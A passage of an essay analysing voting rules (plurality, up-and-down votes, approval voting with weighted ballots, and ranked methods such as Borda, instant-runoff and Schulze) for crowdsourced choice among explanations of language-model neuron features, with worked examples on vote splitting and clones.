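A voter who must choose from a list of bad explanations will pick the least bad one, and that vote will look like support. Suppose four of ten voters think every explanation is wrong, and the other six split three, two and one. Only three voters support the leading explanation, but if the other four have no way to object, it could get five or more votes.

A player of the Neuronpedia game suggested such an option, and Lin agreed that the existing "skip" button wasn't enough. A player might skip out of boredom, while an explicit objection gives information about the neuron. The researcher Neel Nanda asked for a button to mark neurons that have a jumble of meanings.

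Kim and colleagues distinguish features whose explanations miss a real pattern from features that activate on texts with no coherent pattern. The first kind needs a new explanation, but the second may not have a good one. A ballot could therefore offer "there is a pattern, but none of these describes it" and "I see no pattern", as well as a way to skip.

The option "I see no pattern" is especially useful because people easily find patterns in noise. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. The site could occasionally include random sets to learn how often its voters see patterns in them.

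The drawback is that voters may use these options on any difficult feature, since objecting is easier than judging the candidates. Each such ballot is one fewer for choosing among the explanations. The site also needs a threshold for acting on objections, because if one were enough to withdraw an explanation, a careless voter could remove a good one.

### One or two votes per feature

Most of these remedies depend on a reasonable number of votes, which the Neuronpedia game never had. If a feature gets only one vote, that voter decides the result. Some players voted by accident when they clicked on an explanation, until Lin added a warning.

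A second vote helps less than one might expect. If the probabilities that a voter picks each candidate are $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_m$, and the two voters choose independently, they tie with probability

$$1 - \sum_{k=1}^{m} p_k^2$$

Two independent voters disagree 42% of the time if two candidates attract 70% and 30% of voters, and 62% of the time if three candidates attract 50%, 30% and 20%. If the site breaks ties at random, adding a second voter doesn't improve the chance of choosing the best candidate. Suppose each voter picks the best candidate with probability $p$. Both pick it with probability $p^2$, and exactly one does with probability $2p(1-p)$. The tie-break is right in half of those split votes, so the total is $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, the same as for one voter. With two candidates and $p = 0.7$, a third voter raises the chance to 78%, but 63% of three-person votes end two to one, so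 one person could have reversed the result by switching sides.

Votes also don't spread evenly. If they land on features at random, the number per feature follows a Poisson distribution. For two candidates with 70% and 30% support, the shares of features with weak results are:

| Average votes per feature | No votes | One vote | One vote each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 7.7% | 81.3% |
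| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 11.4% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 7.6% |

If votes were spread across features at random, with an average of two per feature, about half the features would have no votes, a tie or a winner chosen by one person. Real votes are probably more clustered, because some features attract more visitors than others.

A site can direct voters to particular features, but whether it should concentrate its votes depends on how often the explanation it would show by default, without any votes, is right. Suppose it has 500 votes for 500 features, each with two candidate explanations, and voters are independently right 70% of the time. One vote on each feature gives about 350 correct winners. If the site instead puts five votes on each of 100 features, about 84 of those winners are correct, and the other 400 features keep their defaults. If defaults are right half the time,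 200 of those are correct, for a total of about 284. If defaults are right 70% of the time, perhaps because the site shows the candidate with the best accuracy score, 280 are correct and the total is about 364, whereas one vote per feature would do no better than the defaults alone.

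## One vote per person and the splitting of votes

Plurality is the simplest voting rule. Each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A site can collect each vote with one click and explain the result in a sentence. The Neuronpedia game came close to plurality. Clicking on an explanation cast a vote for it and took the player to the next neuron, although a neuron's own page accepted votes for several explanations. Plurality also works with very few voters, since two or three votes can produce a winner.

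### The case for plurality

In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List (2006) prove that if each ballot names at most one candidate, plurality is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for any combination of votes, treat all voters equally, treat all candidates equally, and make a leading or tied candidate the sole winner if a voter switches to that candidate from another.

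They say the one-name ballot collects less information than would be ideal. Their proof means that a site using this ballot can't improve on plurality just by counting the votes differently. It has to change the ballot or give up one of the proof's conditions. For example, merging near-duplicates before the count gives up equal treatment of candidates, because the result then depends on the candidates' text as well as their vote counts.

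Those conditions are about fairness. The argument that plurality is accurate starts with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, whose assumptions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. There are two candidates, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability $p$ of choosing the correct one, and $p$ is above one half. The voters' mistakes are independent, so knowing that one voter is wrong says nothing about the others. With an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

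$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

which adds up the chances of every possible correct majority. It rises with $n$ and approaches 1. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 51 is right 93% of the time. Small groups gain less: three voters reach 65% and five reach 68%.

The proof in Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows why extra voters help. Two new voters can overturn a majority only if it was ahead by a single vote and they both vote against it. They are more likely to correct a narrowly wrong result than to overturn a narrowly right one, because each is more likely to be right than wrong.

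Misleading examples that all voters see break the independence assumption of Condorcet's jury theorem, even if the votes are secret. One could instead apply the theorem to each feature separately, holding that feature's examples fixed. Voters' mistakes may then be close to independent, but on some features most voters will be wrong, and adding more voters there makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority of 11 voters is right only 25% of the time.

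### More than two candidates

A feature often has three or more explanations, and the best one may attract less than half the votes. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to this case. Voters must still be independent, but each needs only to be more likely to choose the correct candidate than any particular wrong one. The correct candidate is then the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. These are some of their results, with ties counted as failures:

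| Chance that a voter picks each candidate, correct one first | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 66% | 94% | 99% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51% | 77% | 87% |
| 35%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 51% | 88% | 97% |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 27% | 34% | 36% |

In the third row, each voter is right barely a third of the time, but 51 voters do well because their mistakes are spread over four wrong candidates. In the last row, 11 voters do worse than one because they often tie. Few features will get even 11 votes. If five people vote with the chances in the first row and ties are broken at random, the correct candidate wins about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a single voter.

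List and Goodin also calculated how well several rules that use full rankings would do with 51 voters. In four of their five three-candidate cases, plurality was within four percentage points of the best rule, and in the fifth it was 11 points behind. They concluded that the choice of rule matters little for accuracy when the electorate is reasonably large.

That conclusion depends on how they generated the rankings. A simulated voter's second choice depended only on the overall popularity of the remaining candidates, so supporters of one candidate had no special liking for any other. But when people write the explanations themselves, someone who votes for "banana" will very probably prefer "bananas" to "cherry".

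### "Banana", "bananas" and "cherry"

In Johnny Lin's example of near-duplicates, "banana" and "bananas" compete with "cherry". He gave no numbers, so suppose ten people vote on a neuron that responds to bananas. Three vote for "banana", three for "bananas" and four for "cherry". "Cherry" wins because the six voters who had the right idea split their votes between "banana" and "bananas".

More generally, suppose that $s$ voters support an idea and divide evenly among $k$ wordings of it, while $r$ voters support a rival with a single wording. Each wording of the first idea gets $s/k$ votes, so the idea loses when

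$$\frac{s}{k} < r$$

In the example, $s/k$ is 3 and $r$ is 4. If everyone supports one idea or the other, an idea with $k$ wordings needs more than $k/(k+1)$ of the vote to win, which is two-thirds with two wordings, three-quarters with three and five-sixths with five. Goodin and List quote an example from the voting theorist Peter Fishburn in which the majority falls just short of two-thirds. Of 100 voters, 66 rank one option last but split 33 to 33 between the other two, so that option wins with 34.

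An uneven split does less damage, because only the most popular wording has to beat the rival. If five of the six banana voters had chosen "banana", it would have beaten "cherry" by five votes to four.

Vote splitting can also turn the jury theorem against the right answer. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of recognizing bananas and a 40% chance of choosing "cherry". With two equally popular wordings, each gets 30% on average, and "cherry" becomes the likeliest choice. The chance that "cherry" wins is then:

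| Voters | One banana wording | Two banana wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 11 | 25% | 50% |
| 51 | 7% | at least 67% |

The last figure comes from List and Goodin's calculations for candidates with 40%, 30% and 30% support, and it leaves out ties. The candidate with 40% is correct in their example but wrong here, so recruiting more voters makes the wrong candidate more likely to win.

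### Why good explanations suffer most

An accurate explanation describes a real pattern, so many people may find it independently and each put it in their own words. The number of wordings then grows with the support. Suppose 12 people recognize a pattern and spread their votes evenly over six versions of it, while three others agree on one mistaken phrase. The mistaken phrase wins with three votes, because each accurate version gets only two. It would still win if 24 people recognized the pattern and spread their votes evenly over 12 versions.

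This argument assumes that right ideas come in more wordings than wrong ones, which isn't always true. If a feature responds to a single word, the right explanation is short and obvious, such as "pick", and leaves less room for variation than a vaguer, less accurate one like "words about choosing or selecting". Vote splitting would then hurt the wrong idea more. Misleading top examples can also lead many people to the same wrong idea, which they word differently. If the wrong idea has $l$ wordings, the comparison is between $s/k$ and $r/l$, so when both ideas have the same number of wordings, the one with more support stays ahead.

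Vote splitting also does less damage if most people vote for an existing explanation instead of writing their own. Hiding the existing explanations while people write is therefore likely to increase the damage.

Voters can also avoid a split by uniting behind one wording, if they know which is ahead. Goodin and List point to California's 2003 recall election, where 135 candidates ran to replace the governor but five received 98% of the votes. Those voters had polls and a campaign to guide them. Voters on a site that hides its vote counts to prevent herding lack the information they would need to unite this way. I think hiding the counts is still right, but it makes plurality a worse choice.

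### Clones

A candidate can split the vote deliberately. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), Tideman recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, he would have lost to Michelle alone by 23 to 13.

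On those preferences, Michelle and Charlotte are clones. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, even if voters disagree about their order within the group. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing one never changes whether the group wins, or which outside candidate wins if the group loses. Under such a rule, an idea can't gain or lose by appearing in several wordings. Plurality fails this test, but some rules that use ranked ballots pass it.

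A contributor could copy Tideman's trick, without fake accounts or extra votes, by submitting a reworded version of a rival explanation. Neuronpedia may publicly credit contributions to a username, which might discourage some people from trying this, but an honest contributor who adds "bananas" splits the vote in the same way.

Explanations with nearly the same wording aren't necessarily clones. A voter who notices that a neuron activates only on plurals might rank "bananas" first, "plural fruits" second and "banana" last. One such voter is enough to keep "bananas" and "banana" from being clones. Delemazure (2026) notes in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that perfect clones are unlikely in large political elections. They should be more common among explanations, because a feature may have only a handful of voters.

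Plurality ballots can't show whether two candidates are clones. The totals of three, three and four would be the same if the "bananas" voters preferred "cherry" to "banana", in which case "cherry" might deserve to win. Telling these situations apart requires reading the explanations or asking voters for more than one choice.

### Up-and-down voting

Many sites instead let people vote for or against as many candidates as they like. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025) report in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* that Reddit and Stack Exchange rank comments and answers by upvotes minus downvotes. When a player suggested adding downvotes to Neuronpedia, Lin replied that he had allowed only upvotes on instinct and should look into the question.

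Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, study this as a formal rule, in which the candidate with the highest difference wins. They note that removing a losing candidate never changes the winner, as long as voters leave their other votes the same. That condition matters here, because someone who upvoted only "bananas" might well upvote "banana" if "bananas" weren't there. Whether the rule prevents vote splitting therefore depends on how people use it. In the ten-voter example, the net scores could be:

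| How people vote | "banana" | "bananas" | "cherry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote their favorite only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Upvote their favorite, downvote everything else | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Upvote their favorite, downvote only the other fruit | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Upvote every wording of their fruit | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The first two rows have the same result as under plurality. In the third, the banana voters still divide their upvotes, but all six downvote "cherry", which is enough to defeat it. With $k$ evenly supported wordings, each has a net score of $s/k - r$ and the rival has $r - s$. An idea with two wordings then needs more than 57% of voters to win, and the threshold never rises above two-thirds, however many wordings there are. Upvoting every wording works better, since a simple majority is then enough. A site that uses downvotes should therefore tell people to downvote only explanations they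 think are wrong, not correct ones whose wording they like less.

Net scores also have a weakness that plurality doesn't share. In one of Alcantud and Laruelle's examples, a candidate with one approval and no disapprovals beats a candidate with three of each. On a site for explanations, the winner might be a phrase that only its author has read. *Evorus* (2018), a chat assistant whose replies came from crowd workers and bots, partly guarded against this. Workers automatically upvoted their own replies, but a reply needed a score of at least 0.4 times the number of active workers, with each downvote counting half as much as an upvote. With ten workers, a reply could pass with four upvotes and no downvotes, or with five upvotes and at most two downvotes. Such a threshold can exclude explanations with almost no support, but a site that displays only one explanation still has to choose among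 those that pass.

Downvotes may also give early voters more influence. Other users corrected fake downvotes in Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's experiment, but *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) found that a single random downvote significantly lowered the average final score of both posts and comments on Reddit. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) estimates that in an online politics community, an answer was less likely to get an upvote if its earlier votes were mostly negative or it appeared lower on the page. Hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates would therefore matter at least as much if downvotes were allowed.

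## Approving every explanation that fits

In approval voting, each voter marks every candidate they accept, and the candidate with the most marks wins. If everyone in the ten-voter example marks every wording of their fruit, each banana wording beats "cherry" by six votes to four, as it did with upvotes. The two banana wordings tie, but either would be a good choice, and the site can break the tie by accuracy score.

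Approval voting works even if only some voters mark more than one wording. Suppose $s$ voters support an idea with $k$ equally popular wordings. Each marks a favorite, and also marks each of the other wordings with probability $t$. The average number of votes per wording is then

$$\frac{s\,[1+(k-1)t]}{k}$$

Each wording gets all $s$ votes if $t$ is 1, or $s/k$ votes, as under plurality, if $t$ is 0. In the banana example, the two wordings average more than the four votes for "cherry" once more than a third of the banana voters mark both.

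Voters may well stop at the first explanation they like, because reading the rest takes time. In a fixed order, these voters would all stop at whichever banana wording came first, and it would get all six votes. Shuffling the candidates for each voter would instead divide those votes about evenly among the banana wordings, which is the most damaging kind of split. A site that shuffles its candidates should therefore ask for a yes or no on each one.

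People mark several options when invited to. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to identify animals, textures and languages. Each of the three experiments had more than 200 workers, and workers marked two or three options in over 40% of the responses.

Each of those questions had only one right answer, so workers marked several options because they were unsure. Such ballots can still be useful. In one of the paper's examples, one worker thinks an animal is a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If each could name only one animal, they might choose "leopard" and "jaguar", but approval ballots show that both think it could be a cheetah. A voter judging explanations might mark two because they are unsure or because both are right, and the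 ballot doesn't show which.

### The advantage of broad explanations

Suppose a feature responds to cats, and the candidate explanations are "cats" and "animals". If voters see only the top examples, "animals" is true of every one, so a voter who marks every true explanation might mark both or only "animals", but never only "cats". "Animals" then wins if even one voter doubts "cats", perhaps because one example mentions only paws.

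Some voters will refuse "animals" because it is too vague, but they may be too few to defeat it. Suppose that out of 20 voters, 12 mark both explanations, five mark only "animals" and three mark only "cats". "Animals" wins by 17 votes to 15. If the 12 voters who accept both prefer the more exact explanation, they would vote for "cats" under plurality, and it would win by 15 votes to five. Approval voting can therefore produce an error that plurality avoids.

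Adding voters doesn't help. If 90% of people would approve "animals" and 80% would approve "cats", more voters only make "animals" more certain to win. Approval based on top examples alone also measures only recall, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out for ratings.

### Asking when the feature is silent

A site can reduce this advantage by asking "Would this predict when the feature is inactive?" instead of "Does this fit the examples?" Voters would likely approve "animals" for fitting the examples, but it also implies that the feature should activate on "the dog barked". If the feature is inactive on that text, voters have a reason to reject the explanation. The site has to show some texts on which the activation is zero, or voters can only guess.

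On its own, this question favors explanations that are too narrow. "Siamese cats" correctly predicts silence on texts about dogs and horses, but wrongly predicts it on most texts about cats. The site could ask about active and silent texts separately and count an approval only when the voter says yes to both. A shorter version would be "Could you use this explanation to sort the active texts from the silent ones?" This sorting task resembles the detection test that EleutherAI gives to language models.

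Asking voters to mark "the most exact explanation that fits" would also make "animals" less likely to win. But it encourages voters to choose just one, which brings back vote splitting between near-duplicates.

No published experiment appears to have compared these wordings on feature explanations. Shah and colleagues warn that the wording and the interface may strongly influence what workers do. A site could test its question on features whose candidate explanations already have accuracy scores, and check how often a broad explanation gets more approvals than a more accurate one.

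### When a plain count is the best estimate

To find the best way to count the ballots, researchers start with an error model, a statistical assumption about how ballots differ from the correct answer. They then look for the maximum likelihood candidate, the one that would make the observed ballots most probable if it were correct.

In the simplest error model, every voter judges each candidate correctly with the same probability, above one half, and all judgments are independent. *Evaluating approval-based multiwinner voting in terms of robustness to noise* (2020) proves that counting approvals is then a maximum likelihood rule. But this model doesn't fit a contest that includes "animals", because voters accept that wrong answer much more often than they accept "cherry".

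Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?* (2015), assume instead that each voter has a full ranking in mind and approves the top $k$ candidates. Each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of a true ranking, and its probability shrinks by a constant factor with each unit of distance between the two. The result therefore depends on the distance measure. If distance is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings put in opposite orders, the approval winner is always the maximum likelihood candidate.

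Under four other measures of distance, this isn't always true. Suppose five voters approve these pairs of candidates: {b, c}, {b, c}, {a, d}, {a, b} and {a, c}. Candidates a, b and c have three approvals each, but under three of the measures, b and c are more likely than a to be the best candidate. A plain count misses this difference because it ignores which candidates appear together on a ballot.

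In this example, the extra information only breaks a tie. Procaccia and Shah prove that the same is almost always true when the noise is very low or very high, although they find an exception with seven ballots. If each ballot approves exactly one candidate, or all but one, a plain count loses no information and is optimal under mild conditions.

Procaccia and Shah also measured how much accuracy a plain count loses in practice. In an earlier study, workers had ranked four images by number of dots, or four positions of a sliding-tile puzzle by distance from the solution. Each task had four levels of difficulty, with 40 groups of about 20 votes at each level. Procaccia and Shah treated the top two choices in each ranking as approvals and used 90% of the groups to fit a maximum likelihood rule. On the remaining groups, that rule's accuracy was at most 4.5% higher than that of a plain count.

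This gain is small, and the fitted rule requires many past votes on questions with known answers. The result supports using a plain count by default, though neither task had a true but imprecise answer like "animals".

Each worker in this test approved the same number of explanations. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) shows that with ballots of a fixed length, the number of voters needed to recover the full true ranking grows exponentially with the number of candidates. If each voter approves a random number of candidates, it grows only polynomially. This advantage matters less to a site that displays one explanation, since it only has to find the top of the ranking.

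### Shorter ballots and better-informed voters

When voters decide how many candidates to mark, the length of a ballot may show how much they know. Someone who recognizes a language will probably mark only that one, while someone who is guessing may mark half the list. In *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) study when a voting rule should give shorter ballots more weight.

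They assume that one candidate, $a$, is correct, and that voters fill in their ballots independently. The probability that a voter submits a set of approvals $A$ is

$$P(A \mid a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\phi^{\,d(a,A)}$$

where $d(a,A)$ measures how far the ballot is from a perfect one, which would mark only $a$. The number $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, so more distant ballots are less likely, and $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of all the ballots adds up their distances in the exponent. The maximum likelihood candidate is therefore the one with the smallest total distance from the ballots.

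Suppose the distance depends only on the ballot's length $j$ and on whether it includes $a$. Call it $d_{\text{in}}(j)$ if the ballot includes $a$ and $d_{\text{out}}(j)$ if it doesn't. If no ballot included $a$, the total would be the sum of the $d_{\text{out}}$ values, which is the same for every candidate. Each ballot that does include $a$ reduces this total by

$$w_j = d_{\text{out}}(j) - d_{\text{in}}(j)$$

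The winner is the candidate with the largest sum of $w_j$ over the ballots that mark it. This is approval voting in which each ballot's weight depends on its length. Shorter ballots get more weight exactly when $w_j$ falls as $j$ rises.

The Hamming distance counts the candidates that the voter judged wrongly. If the ballot includes $a$, the other $j-1$ marks are errors. If it doesn't, all $j$ marks are errors and so is the omission of $a$, for a total of $j+1$. Then

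$$w_j = (j+1) - (j-1) = 2$$

Every ballot has the same weight, so the result is ordinary approval voting.

The Jaccard distance divides the number of errors by the number of candidates that are marked, correct or both. If the ballot includes $a$, there are $j-1$ errors among $j$ such candidates. If it doesn't, there are $j+1$ errors among $j+1$. Then

$$w_j = \frac{j+1}{j+1} - \frac{j-1}{j} = \frac{1}{j}$$

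Each voter now has one vote, split equally among the candidates they approve. Under this model, a long ballot that includes the right candidate is almost as far from the truth as one that leaves it out, so a long ballot is weak evidence about which candidate is right.

Both of these models give every voter the same $\phi$. Allouche and colleagues also tested a rule that estimates each voter's reliability from the length of the ballot. If a voter judges each of $m$ candidates correctly with probability $p$, the expected number of approvals is

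$$p + (m-1)(1-p) = (m-1) - (m-2)p$$

Setting this equal to the actual length $j$ gives the estimate $\hat p = (m-1-j)/(m-2)$. The best weight for a voter whose reliability is known is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the rule uses $\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$. With six candidates, the weight of each approval is:

| Approvals on the ballot | Hamming (scaled to 1) | Jaccard | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
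| 1 | 1 | 1 | very large |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | very large, negative |

The rule keeps $\hat p$ slightly away from 0 and 1, since otherwise the weights in the first and last rows would be infinite. In the fourth row, the rule assumes that someone who marks four of six candidates is wrong more often than right, so their approval counts against a candidate.

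### Three image-annotation tasks

Allouche and colleagues tested the rules on data that Shah and colleagues had collected. The animal and texture tasks each had 16 images with six options per image, and the language task had 25 images of text with eight options per image.

They first checked whether shorter ballots were more reliable. For each ballot length, they calculated the chance that an approval picked at random from the ballot was the right answer. In all three tasks, this chance fell as ballots got longer. If length were unrelated to reliability, it would have stayed about the same, because ballots with two approvals would have included the right answer twice as often as ballots with one.

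They then applied the rules to 25 batches of voters for each size of electorate. Weights of $1/j$ were slightly more accurate than plain approval voting in all three tasks, especially with few voters. The rule based on estimated reliability was significantly more accurate for animals and languages, especially with many voters, but no better for textures. This may be because a single ballot gives a poor estimate of a person's reliability.

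The results favor $1/j$ for features with few votes, though the improvement was small. Allouche and colleagues also note that giving more weight to short ballots can fail when voters mark one option without having any idea of the answer, or when a large group is confidently wrong while the experts hesitate. Misleading top examples, such as the BERT neuron's Quora sentences, could easily cause the second problem, because only voters who had also seen other texts would have reason to hesitate.

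### Near-duplicates lengthen informed ballots

Each question in the image tasks had one right answer, but a feature can have several accurate explanations in different words. If the six banana voters mark both "banana" and "bananas", weights of $1/j$ count each approval as half a vote, so each banana wording gets three votes and "cherry" wins again with four. In general, when all $s$ supporters mark all $k$ wordings, each wording gets $s/k$ votes, the same as in an evenly split plurality vote.

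The rule based on estimated reliability can do even more damage. Suppose four of six candidates are wordings of the right idea. A voter who recognizes the idea and marks all four lowers each one's score by 1.10, while a voter who marks only one candidate, a wrong one, gives it a very large weight. A site should therefore merge near-duplicates before giving short ballots extra weight, and measure a ballot's length by the number of different ideas marked on it.

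These weights don't reduce the advantage of broad explanations either. If "cats" and "animals" are the only candidates, a ballot that approves both adds the same amount to each, and every other ballot approves only one, so the winner is the same as under plain approval voting.

A site could also ask voters how sure they are. For *dopanim* (2024), a set of images of easily confused animals, annotators could divide likelihood among several possible answers. In general, the more likelihood they gave their top answer, the more often it was right, and weighting a majority vote by these likelihoods improved the accuracy of a classifier trained on the results. On a site for explanations, a voter could approve both "banana" and "bananas" and still report being confident.

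A site could also estimate reliability from a voter's record on many features. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2022), in *Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic*, use separate probabilities for approving a right candidate, $p$, and a wrong one, $q$, in a model that allows several winners. The voter's weight is

$$\ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$$

A voter who approves 70% of correct candidates and 40% of wrong ones has a weight of 1.25, while one who approves both kinds equally often has a weight of zero. Approving several correct wordings doesn't lower a voter's weight in this model, as long as the site counts them all as correct.

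### Paying for honest ballots

Voters also need a reason to fill in their ballots carefully. If a site pays a fixed amount or awards points for each ballot, the quickest way to earn them is to mark everything or mark one candidate at random. Shah and colleagues designed a payment to prevent this. They mix questions with known answers in with the others, and pay a bonus that depends on those questions. If the worker's approvals include the right answer every time, the bonus is

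$$M(1-\rho)^{e}$$

where $M$ is the full bonus, $e$ is the number of wrong options marked, and $\rho$ is the penalty for each one. If the worker misses the right answer even once, the bonus is zero.

Suppose the full bonus is $1, the penalty is 10%, and there is one known question. A worker thinks an animal is a cheetah with probability 70% and a leopard with probability 30%. Marking only "cheetah" earns 70 cents on average, and marking both earns 90 cents for certain. Adding a third animal would reduce this to 81 cents, so the worker earns the most by marking exactly the two animals they consider possible.

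If the worker thinks there is only a 5% chance that the animal is a leopard, it is better to mark only "cheetah", which earns 95 cents on average. Shah and colleagues prove that no payment rule can always make it best to mark every option with a non-zero chance. They therefore assume that people treat very small chances as zero, so any option a worker considers possible has a probability above $\rho$. Under that assumption, honest marking earns the most on average, and no other payment rule with this property gives as little to someone who marks everything. With six options and two known questions, that person would get about 35 cents.

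In all three tasks in their experiments, workers behaved differently under this payment than under a fixed bonus, and none gave negative feedback about it. The experiments were a basic check of how people responded and didn't test whether combining the ballots gave more accurate answers.

This method requires a site to already know the best explanation for some features. Each question about those features must also have only one right candidate, because a voter who correctly marked both "banana" and "bananas" would lose part of the bonus. Including "animals" as a wrong option for a cat feature would give voters a financial reason to reject explanations that are too broad. This option is fair only if the site also shows voters texts about other animals that don't activate the feature.

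## Ranked ballots and pairwise comparisons

On a ranked ballot, the voter puts all the candidates in order, so the ballot also shows which explanation a "bananas" voter would choose next. There are many ways to count ranked ballots, and different methods can produce different winners from the same ballots.

Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give a 12-voter example in which several of these counts can be compared. With fruit explanations in place of their letters, the ballots are:

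| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "banana" | "bananas" | "cherry" | "grape" |
| 2 | "bananas" | "banana" | "cherry" | "grape" |
| 4 | "cherry" | "grape" | "bananas" | "banana" |
| 3 | "grape" | "bananas" | "banana" | "cherry" |

Under plurality, "cherry" wins with four first places. If nobody had submitted "bananas", "banana" would have had five and won.

### Five counts

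**Borda** gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. With four candidates, first place is worth three points and last place is worth none. "Bananas" wins with 22 points, "cherry" and "grape" have 17 each, and "banana" has 16.

**Instant-runoff** eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, moves each of those ballots to its next remaining candidate, and repeats until one candidate is left. It eliminates "bananas" first, and those two ballots move to "banana". It eliminates "grape" next, and those three ballots also move to "banana", which then beats "cherry" by eight to four.

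The other three rules use head-to-head comparisons, which count how many voters rank one candidate above another. A candidate that beats every other candidate is the Condorcet winner. This example has no Condorcet winner because both banana wordings beat "cherry" by 8 to 4, "cherry" beats "grape" by 9 to 3, and "grape" beats both banana wordings by 7 to 5. This loop is called a majority cycle, and the three rules resolve it differently.

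**Kemeny** picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter who puts one pair of candidates in the opposite order. The ranking "bananas", "banana", "cherry", "grape" has 28 disagreements, the fewest of the 24 possible rankings, so "bananas" wins. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022) note in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* that this ranking is hard to compute with many candidates and hard for outsiders to check. Five explanations have only 120 possible rankings, which a computer can check instantly, but ten have more than 3.6 million.

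**Ranked Pairs** sorts the head-to-head results by margin and accepts them from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It accepts the 9–3 results ("cherry" over "grape" and "bananas" over "banana"), then the 8–4 results. It skips both 7–5 results because "grape" is already below the banana wordings, which leaves "bananas" in first place.

The **Schulze** rule compares chains of victories, and a chain is as strong as its smallest margin. "Bananas" beats "cherry" by four votes and "cherry" beats "grape" by six, so the chain from "bananas" to "grape" has a strength of four. The strongest chain back is the direct victory of "grape" over "bananas", by two votes. "Bananas" has a stronger chain to every rival than that rival has back, so it wins. According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), more than 200 organizations use this rule, including Debian and the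 Python Software Foundation.

| Rule | Winner | Winner without "bananas" |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | "cherry" | "banana" |
| Borda | "bananas" | tie between "banana" and "cherry" |
| Instant-runoff | "banana" | "banana" |
| Kemeny | "bananas" | "banana" |
| Ranked Pairs | "bananas" | "banana" |
| Schulze | "bananas" | "banana" |

Kemeny, Ranked Pairs and Schulze always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, but instant-runoff may not. Suppose two voters rank "kittens", "cats", "tigers", two rank "tigers", "cats", "kittens", and one puts "cats" first. "Cats" beats each rival by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, but instant-runoff eliminates it first because only one voter ranks it first.

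Extra support can also hurt a candidate under instant-runoff. In a 25-voter example from Grossi, candidate c wins the final round by 17 to 8. If two voters move c up their ballots, a different opponent reaches the final and beats c by 13 to 12.

### What a duplicate does to the count

Instant-runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze are independent of clones, but Borda and Kemeny, like plurality, are not. Under instant-runoff, when one wording of an idea is eliminated, its ballots move to another wording of the same idea. Ranked Pairs and Schulze depend on the size of each majority, and a second wording has the same majorities against other ideas as the first.

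Kemeny adds up disagreements, so it counts a repeated majority each time it appears. If the banana idea had four wordings that every voter ranked together, "grape" would win. Overriding the narrow victory of "grape" over the banana wordings would add two disagreements for each wording, or eight in total, while overriding the victory of "cherry" over "grape" would add only six.

Under Borda, a duplicate can help its own idea, whereas under plurality it can hurt it. Suppose six voters prefer "cherry" and four prefer "banana". With only these two candidates, "cherry" wins by six points to four. If someone adds "bananas" and every voter ranks it just below "banana", then "banana" wins by 14 points to 12 for "cherry", although no voter has changed their preference between the two.

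In general, let $s$ voters support an idea with $k$ wordings and $r$ voters support a rival with one. If everyone ranks the wordings in the same order, the best one gets $ks + (k-1)r$ points and the rival gets $kr$. The idea wins when

$$s > \frac{r}{k}$$

An idea with two wordings needs just over a third of the voters to win under Borda, but just over two-thirds under plurality if its votes split evenly between the wordings. Under Borda, a contributor could therefore help an explanation by submitting a slightly worse copy of it. This advantage disappears if the voters on each side are evenly divided over which wording is better, because the two wordings then share the points equally and the idea again needs a majority.

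The extra candidate doesn't have to be a perfect clone. In Grossi's simplified US presidential election, Gore is the Condorcet winner and beats Bush 51 to 49 in every 100 votes. Borda elects Bush by 246 points to 200 because Bush's supporters all rank Buchanan second, which pushes Gore down to third on their ballots. Without Buchanan, Gore would win by 149 points to 147.

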